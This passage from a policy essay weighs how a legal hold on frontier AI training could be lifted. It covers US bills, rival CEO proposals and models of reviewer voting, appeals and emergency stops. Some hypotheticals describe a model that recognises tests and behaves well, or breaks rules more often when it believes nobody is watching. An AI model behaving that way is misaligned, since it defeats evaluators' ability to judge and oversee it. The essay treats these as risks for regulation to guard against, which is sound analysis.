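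California's SB 813 would have moved the burden onto the public. Under a 2025 version, developers could ask private bodies licensed by the state to certify their models. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to prefer lenient certifiers. AB 1405 addresses part of that problem by requiring auditors to enrol and limiting their ties to the companies they audit.

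The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. An official in the Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess these developers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk".

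That is a demanding standard. Suppose officials thought there was a 20% chance that a planned model would escape human control, but not for at least two years. The lifting rule would keep it on hold at any threshold discussed here. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could argue that the danger was neither imminent nor likely, and the government would have to prove otherwise.

Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would require developers to get federal approval. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI. According to the sponsors' summary, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the pause would last until a new regulator is "up and running" and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing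 models. After that, developers would need approval before deployment.

This exit condition, like the one that ended the American pause on virus research, concerns institutions rather than evidence. It is easy to verify, but a president who wanted to end this pause could quickly set up a weak department, and one who wanted to continue it could leave the department unstaffed. The ban on superintelligence has no exit condition, so only a new act of Congress could lift it.

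### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published competing plans within hours of each other. Amodei's is a set of principles for legislation, which he issued together with the news that Anthropic had delayed its next model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five:

- Developers assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
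- Government agencies, or third parties they license, test and audit models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the authorities can block its release, training or internal use through a clear procedure.
- Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
- Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency can extend the wait.
- The authorities can block a model that reaches a given level of capability without meeting matching safety standards.

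The second principle puts the burden on the government, which must find an unacceptable risk. The fifth seems to put it on the developer, whose model can't go ahead unless it meets the standards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thinks the two principles together amount to something close to a licence to train, even where no danger is imminent. That would go much further than the FRONTIER Act.

The waiting period is a small capability hold meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can study them, which Amodei calls "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". It ends by default after 60 to 90 days, when the developer may use the new model unless the agency steps in, much as a drug trial may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. An agency with too few staff could let the period run out before anyone had examined the model properly. Anthropic is trying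 a 14-day version on itself, with an exception for safety research.

Amodei wants a defined procedure partly because the government has already stopped models without one. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to both. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, reports that a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, prompted the controls. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* suggests that officials may have wanted a fix for that jailbreak, a fix for every jailbreak, or just an apology.

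When Altman announced his essay with Brockman, he wrote, "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people," and added that society would soon have to decide where those limits lie. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it went far enough beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable.

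A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, which puts the burden of proof on developers more plainly than Amodei's second principle does. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. The essay doesn't specify whom developers would have to persuade. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay also gives governments no specific role and doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

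OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

One reason is that models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, 1 in 2⁶⁰. If the first divides the passage into 20 pieces, its perplexity is 2³, or 8. If the second divides it into 25, its perplexity is 2²·⁴, or about 5.3. The second looks better, although both predicted the passage equally well. Companies could correct for this by measuring per character, but perplexity would still miss improvements from letting a model reason step by step. Diario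 TI reports that OpenAI calculates its own figures on internal code, which outsiders can't check.

The two plans are compatible in principle, since a law could adopt OpenAI's limits and have Amodei's agency enforce them. Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common standard. As the plans stand, only Amodei's would bind a company that refused to cooperate.

### Would the rules protect the incumbents?

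David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), in August 2026 he called testing and approving models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. He expects the wait for approval to slow American companies so much that China wins. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies couldn't afford to follow rules that Anthropic and OpenAI can easily pay for.

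Most of the proposals exempt small companies. The framework Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. But a smaller company that grew past those limits would have to meet all the rules at once, while competing with companies that had helped write them.

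While a capability hold lasted, companies behind the frontier could keep training up to the limit, so the leaders would gradually lose their advantage. But when it ended, the companies with the most money for evidence and lawyers would probably be the first to get permission to exceed the limit. Critics are therefore right to worry about the approval process, but it would be odd for a market leader to want the hold itself.

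Others worry more about the government. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Londono's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten free expression. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would address much of this concern, but they would slow an agency that needed to act quickly.

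### The next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote.

This makes an AI law more likely, but not one that President Trump opposes. He has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Without Republican votes, Democrats would be four votes short of the 60 most bills need in the Senate, and about 31 representatives and 11 senators short of overriding a veto. The Sanders and Casar bill faced long odds in the old Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and it would still need the president's signature in the new one.

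Narrower bills have better prospects. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants to pass his kill switch bill before the old Congress ends. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted her changes. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Democrats also disagree about who should handle AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work from them.

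As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding new duties in areas such as audits and incident reporting. The most important change in Trahan's outline is that stricter state laws would remain in force. Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits.

A federal law that set only a minimum standard could give states a say in when a hold ends. If California had its own hold, developers there might still need the state's permission after a federal agency had given its approval, much as TEPCO had to wait for Niigata's governor to agree. A developer might avoid this by training in another state, unless California's law applied to the company as well as its data centres.

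## How could authority be divided among these bodies?

A developer has the evidence but profits from restarting. An institute can test a system but must leave any ban to a body such as a legislature, which can't do the testing itself. A procedure for ending a capability hold will therefore probably involve several bodies, and the result will depend on whether each can block an approval or grant one.

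### How many reviewers should have to agree?

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising people who sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone approves it. In a polyarchy, a project that one person rejects can go to another, so a single approval is enough. A hierarchy approves fewer projects, both good and bad, so it makes fewer mistaken approvals but more mistaken refusals than a polyarchy.

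*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends this to committees that require any given number of approvals. Suppose three reviewers judge AI systems independently, and each approves 10% of unsafe systems and 80% of safe ones. If each reviewer approves a system with probability p, all three approve it with probability p³, and at least two approve it with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

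| Approvals required | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Effect of passing on the odds of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 51% | × 512 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 90% | × 32 |
| One of three | 27% | 99% | × 3.7 |

The best rule depends on how bad each mistake is. If 20% of systems are unsafe, requiring all three approvals does the least expected harm when wrongly lifting the hold is more than about 57 times as bad as wrongly continuing it. Below that ratio, requiring two approvals is better. At the ratio of 99 used earlier, the hold should end only if all three bodies agree, even though this rule blocks nearly half of all safe systems.

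A split vote is fairly weak evidence. Two approvals and one refusal multiply the odds of safety by about 14, from 4:1 to 57:1, but the regulator needs odds of 99:1.

### When the reviewers share a mistake

These figures are correct only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose that in 5% of unsafe cases the developer's evidence misleads all three, perhaps because the model recognised the tests and behaved well. Requiring unanimity would then let through about 5% of unsafe systems instead of 0.1%. A unanimous approval would multiply the odds of safety by only 10, and the developer in the burden-of-proof example needed a factor of about 25, so the regulator would do better to keep the hold even if all three reviewers approved.

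A fourth reviewer who read the same evidence would make things worse. The share of unsafe systems that pass would barely change, but the share of safe ones would fall from 51% to 41%, so unanimous approval would multiply the odds that a system is safe by only 8. Having the three reviewers run separate tests would help much more. If those tests cut the misleading cases from 5% to 1%, unanimous approval would multiply the odds by about 47.

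In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured how often AI reviewers share mistakes. They had 28 language models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority barely helped. Freely downloadable models from different families did better, but their errors still had an average correlation of about 0.6 in the statistical model Li and Hai fitted. By their formula, if each reviewer is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among infinitely many reviewers with that correlation is still wrong about 14% of the time.

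Li and Hai also chose voting rules according to how serious each kind of mistake was. This produced about four-fifths of the improvement over simple majority voting, and allowing for shared errors produced the rest. The tasks all had known answers, unlike a decision on a capability hold. Still, an institute that checks a developer's evidence with three copies of one AI model should count them as roughly one reviewer.

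Human reviewers can fail together in other ways. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists his three reasons: shared errors, guards who leave the work to each other, and people who take more risks because they feel protected. The paper's simulation of a simple security system supported two of the three. An AI institute might likewise skip a tedious check because it expects the panel to do it, while the developer attempts a riskier training run because both bodies are watching.

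Reviewers may also vote strategically. Under a unanimity rule, a reviewer's refusal matters only if everyone else approves. She may conclude that the others must have seen good evidence, and approve despite her own doubts. In the example above, if the other two approve and she has doubts, the odds of safety are still 57 to 1. Those odds are enough for her to approve if she thinks lifting the hold by mistake is only nine times as bad as keeping it by mistake. If all three reason this way, their unanimous approval is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

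*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that strategic jurors can convict more innocent people and acquit more guilty ones under a unanimity rule than under majority rule. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) finds that many people in small groups voted strategically, although the groups' verdicts fitted the theory less well. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) defends unanimity by considering mistrials and jurors who can talk to each other. A certifier could reduce the problem of strategic voting by asking reviewers to report what they found as well as how they would vote.

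### Pressure on the reviewers

A unanimous approval could also mean that somebody controls the reviewers. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, that freed a defendant if all the judges voted to convict him. Dewan argues that this made sense if a ruler might have bribed or threatened the whole court, because honest judges would rarely all agree, so even one dissent was a sign that the judges were free.

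The same reasoning applies to the three reviewers. If the chance that the developer controls all of them is above about 3.6%, a unanimous approval is weaker evidence of safety than two approvals and a refusal. A regulator shouldn't copy the Sanhedrin's rule, because a developer could get around it by leaving one reviewer free to object. But it could have a different body appoint each reviewer and, as the Sanhedrin did, have junior reviewers give their opinions first so that they don't defer to senior ones.

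*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) uses the same two kinds of error to study how NASA was organised before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven astronauts in January 1986. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials challenged the advice by telephone, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. One engineer later testified that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. A reviewer's veto gives little protection if a customer eager to proceed can reverse the burden of proof.

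### One application, step by step

The procedure below is invented, but each step borrows from the drug and nuclear systems or from the AI proposals.

| Step | Who must show what | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature sets the rules in advance | It puts the burden on developers, who must show that the risk is below 1% | The existing standard and the hold stay in force |
| The developer files a safety case | The developer must cover every danger on the regulator's list | The regulator names what is missing within 14 days, and the hold continues |
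| The institute repeats the key tests | The developer must give access; the institute needn't prove danger | The developer can't rely on a result that the institute couldn't repeat. If the institute is late, the regulator hires another laboratory |
| A panel publishes its opinion | Nobody; the panel only advises | The regulator decides without it and says so publicly |
| The regulator decides within 120 days | The developer must have met the legal standard | The hold continues, the regulator refunds its fee, and the developer can ask a court to order a decision |

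Suppose a developer applies on 1 March to train a model with ten times the computing power the hold allows. On 12 March the regulator replies that the safety case has no plan for how staff would stop the run if the monitors failed. The developer adds one, and the 120 days begin. As with a clinical hold on a drug trial, the developer only has to fix the problems the regulator has named.

The institute runs its own versions of the tests behind the four results that the safety case most depends on. It confirms three of them. For the fourth, the developer had reported that its smaller models broke the rules in 0.1% of trials when they seemed to believe nobody was watching, but the institute finds a rate of 2%.

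The discrepancy falls far short of proving that the larger model would be dangerous, so it might have no effect if the regulator carried the burden of proof. Here the developer carries that burden and can no longer rely on the result. It therefore narrows its application to the first tenth of the training run and promises to test the model again before asking for more.

Seven of the panel's nine members think the risk from this smaller request is below 1%. The other two disagree because nobody has tested the monitors against several copies of the model working together. On day 112 the regulator approves the first tenth, requires that test before any further training, and publishes its answer to the two dissenters.

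In this procedure, only the regulator can approve or refuse. Reviewers give reasons as well as the yes or no that Sah and Stiglitz assume, so the regulator can refuse if an objection is fatal and approve with a condition if it isn't. But a weak or compromised regulator can ignore good advice. The legislature could reduce that risk by requiring the regulator to refuse whenever the institute finds that a central claim is false.

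*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) instead proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block the training of new models. That would prevent politicians or managers from overruling the experts. It would also leave the experts to decide how much risk everyone else should bear, unless Congress set the standard beforehand.

### Relaxing the hold in stages

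If half of the systems that would turn out unsafe show a warning sign in the first tenth of a run, a clean first tenth halves the odds that a system is unsafe. But as with a monthly risk limit, the small risks from each stage add up, so the legislature's 1% limit has to cover the whole run, not each stage.

The regulator could also relax a hold by changing how companies must divide their computing power. AI Futures Project suggests starting with a complete stop and later requiring companies to use, for example, 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Companies could use the remaining 5% to make models more capable. The regulator would measure capability and adjust the percentages.

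Adjustments like these are easier to reverse than a decision to end the hold, but somebody has to keep choosing the numbers. Scher and colleagues say that many of the thresholds in their draft treaty are guesses, and they think such details could be settled outside the treaty. They cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country works out the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. A legislature could similarly set the acceptable risk and leave the percentages to the regulator.

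Each permission should expire at the end of its stage. By the ninth of ten stages, the developer will have spent most of the money and officials will have approved the project eight times, so they may be reluctant to stop it. If training stops automatically after each stage, the developer has to present new evidence to continue, and the regulator doesn't have to intervene to stop it.

### Appeals

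A right of appeal changes how often unsafe systems pass, even if the appeal body is only as accurate as the regulator. Suppose that the regulator and an independent appeal body each pass 2.8% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, and that the losing side always appeals when it can. If only developers can appeal, 5.5% of unsafe systems and 99% of safe ones eventually pass, because every rejected system gets a second review. If only opponents can appeal, about 0.1% of unsafe systems and 80% of safe ones pass.

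The legislature could reduce this effect by having the appeal body consider only whether the regulator followed the law and answered the evidence. If the regulator failed to do either, the appeal body would send the case back for a new decision, and the hold would continue in the meantime.

Opponents need time to appeal an approval before training starts, because the model may already exist by the time they win a later appeal. The regulator could publish each approval 30 days before it takes effect. If a project needed approval at ten stages, this would add 300 days, so the regulator might apply the full wait only to the first stage and to any stage where the developer changes its plan.

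### Who can bring the hold back?

Stopping a training run for a month is much less harmful than wrongly letting it continue, so the rules for stopping should be closer to a polyarchy. Suppose that the regulator, the institute and the developer's own safety staff would each independently notice 60% of real emergencies and raise a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases. If any of them can stop the run, they catch 94% of emergencies and stop 14% of harmless runs. If all three have to agree, they catch only 22% of emergencies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would similarly let technical staff or leaders trigger an emergency pause, but require a safety case before the project moves to the next stage of development.

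Nuclear law shows how a regulator could be allowed to act on less evidence, but not on a rumour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can issue an order that takes effect immediately if it has "adequate evidence", a test similar to the one American police must meet to arrest somebody. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), anyone who challenges such an order must offer evidence that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". According to the NRC (Federal Register, 2015), the order stays in force during the challenge, but the agency's staff must still persuade the judge in the end. The hearing must be quick, although the judge can delay it for good cause.

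People can disagree about whether the test is met. In 2020, NRC staff barred Joseph Shea of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, from licensed nuclear work with immediate effect. He asked for the order to be set aside, arguing that the staff lacked adequate evidence of deliberate misconduct.

For AI, any of the three bodies could impose a 30-day stop. It would lapse unless the regulator found adequate evidence of a danger that the original approval hadn't considered. If the regulator did, the full hold would return, and the developer would again have to prove safety. A stop that lapses by default is riskier than one that continues, but if stops continued by default, a single accusation could cancel a permission that took months to earn.

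### When a rival is catching up

If a rival not bound by the hold is about to build the same kind of system, the government may press the certifier to end the hold early.

The lifting rule can take this into account. Let r be the chance that the rival will build such a system anyway before the hold ends, and suppose that it would be dangerous in the same cases. Lifting the hold then causes a disaster only when the rival wouldn't have caused one, so lifting is better when

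q(1 − r)L < (1 − q)D.

With L = 99D, a 50% chance that the rival goes ahead raises the threshold for q from 1% to about 2%, and a 90% chance raises it to about 9%. If q is 20%, the government should lift the hold only if it is more than 96% sure that the rival will build the system anyway.

This leaves out the fear of losing the lead. If losing it would be ten times as bad as a needless delay, even if the rival's system turned out to be safe, the government would need to be only about 68% sure. People who disagree about ending a hold early may therefore agree about the rival and the technology, and disagree only about how bad it would be to lose the lead.

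A fixed standard keeps the threshold at 1% whatever the rival does, while a moving standard lets it rise as the rival advances, as AI Futures Project suggests for its cap on monthly risk. The best argument for a moving standard is that a hold has little value if it only changes which country causes the disaster. A government that expects this is also unlikely to respect a fixed standard, and if it panics and abandons the standard, it will probably follow no procedure. A moving standard can also become stricter. For example, AI Futures Project would have the United States respond in kind if China regulated its own developers.

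The case for a fixed standard is that one that changes with a rival's progress can create a race. If two countries each relax their limits when the other advances, each relaxation gives the other a reason to relax further. Lifting an American hold could also speed up China's progress. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at roughly four to eight months, but thinks much of China's progress comes from using American algorithms and training on the outputs of American models.

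Evidence about a rival is also easy to exaggerate. In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was building a large lead in long-range missiles. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. Developers who want a hold to end would have a strong incentive to promote the most alarming estimate of Chinese progress, and much of the evidence would be secret.

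A government could keep the safety standard fixed and give elected leaders a separate power to override it. The Endangered Species Act works somewhat like this. Since 1978, a committee made up mainly of senior federal officials has been able to exempt a project even when biologists find that it threatens a species, if there is no reasonable alternative and the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of saving the species.

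Under an AI version, the certifier would publish its honest estimate of the danger. Anyone who wanted to lift the hold anyway would have to prove that the rival was close and that better security or negotiation wouldn't solve the problem. The override would expire after a few months unless the leaders renewed it. A determined president could still misuse this power, but voters would know that he had accepted the risk and that the certifier hadn't called the system safe.

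The other solution is to bring the rival into the hold, as Plan A would. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* notes that neither country would then have to worry about the other cutting corners. This lowers r but doesn't eliminate it. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* warns that no pause can stop every covert project, and that the risk that somebody secretly builds superintelligence grows as a pause continues. The certifier would therefore have to use inspectors' reports to update its estimate of r each time it considered extending the hold.
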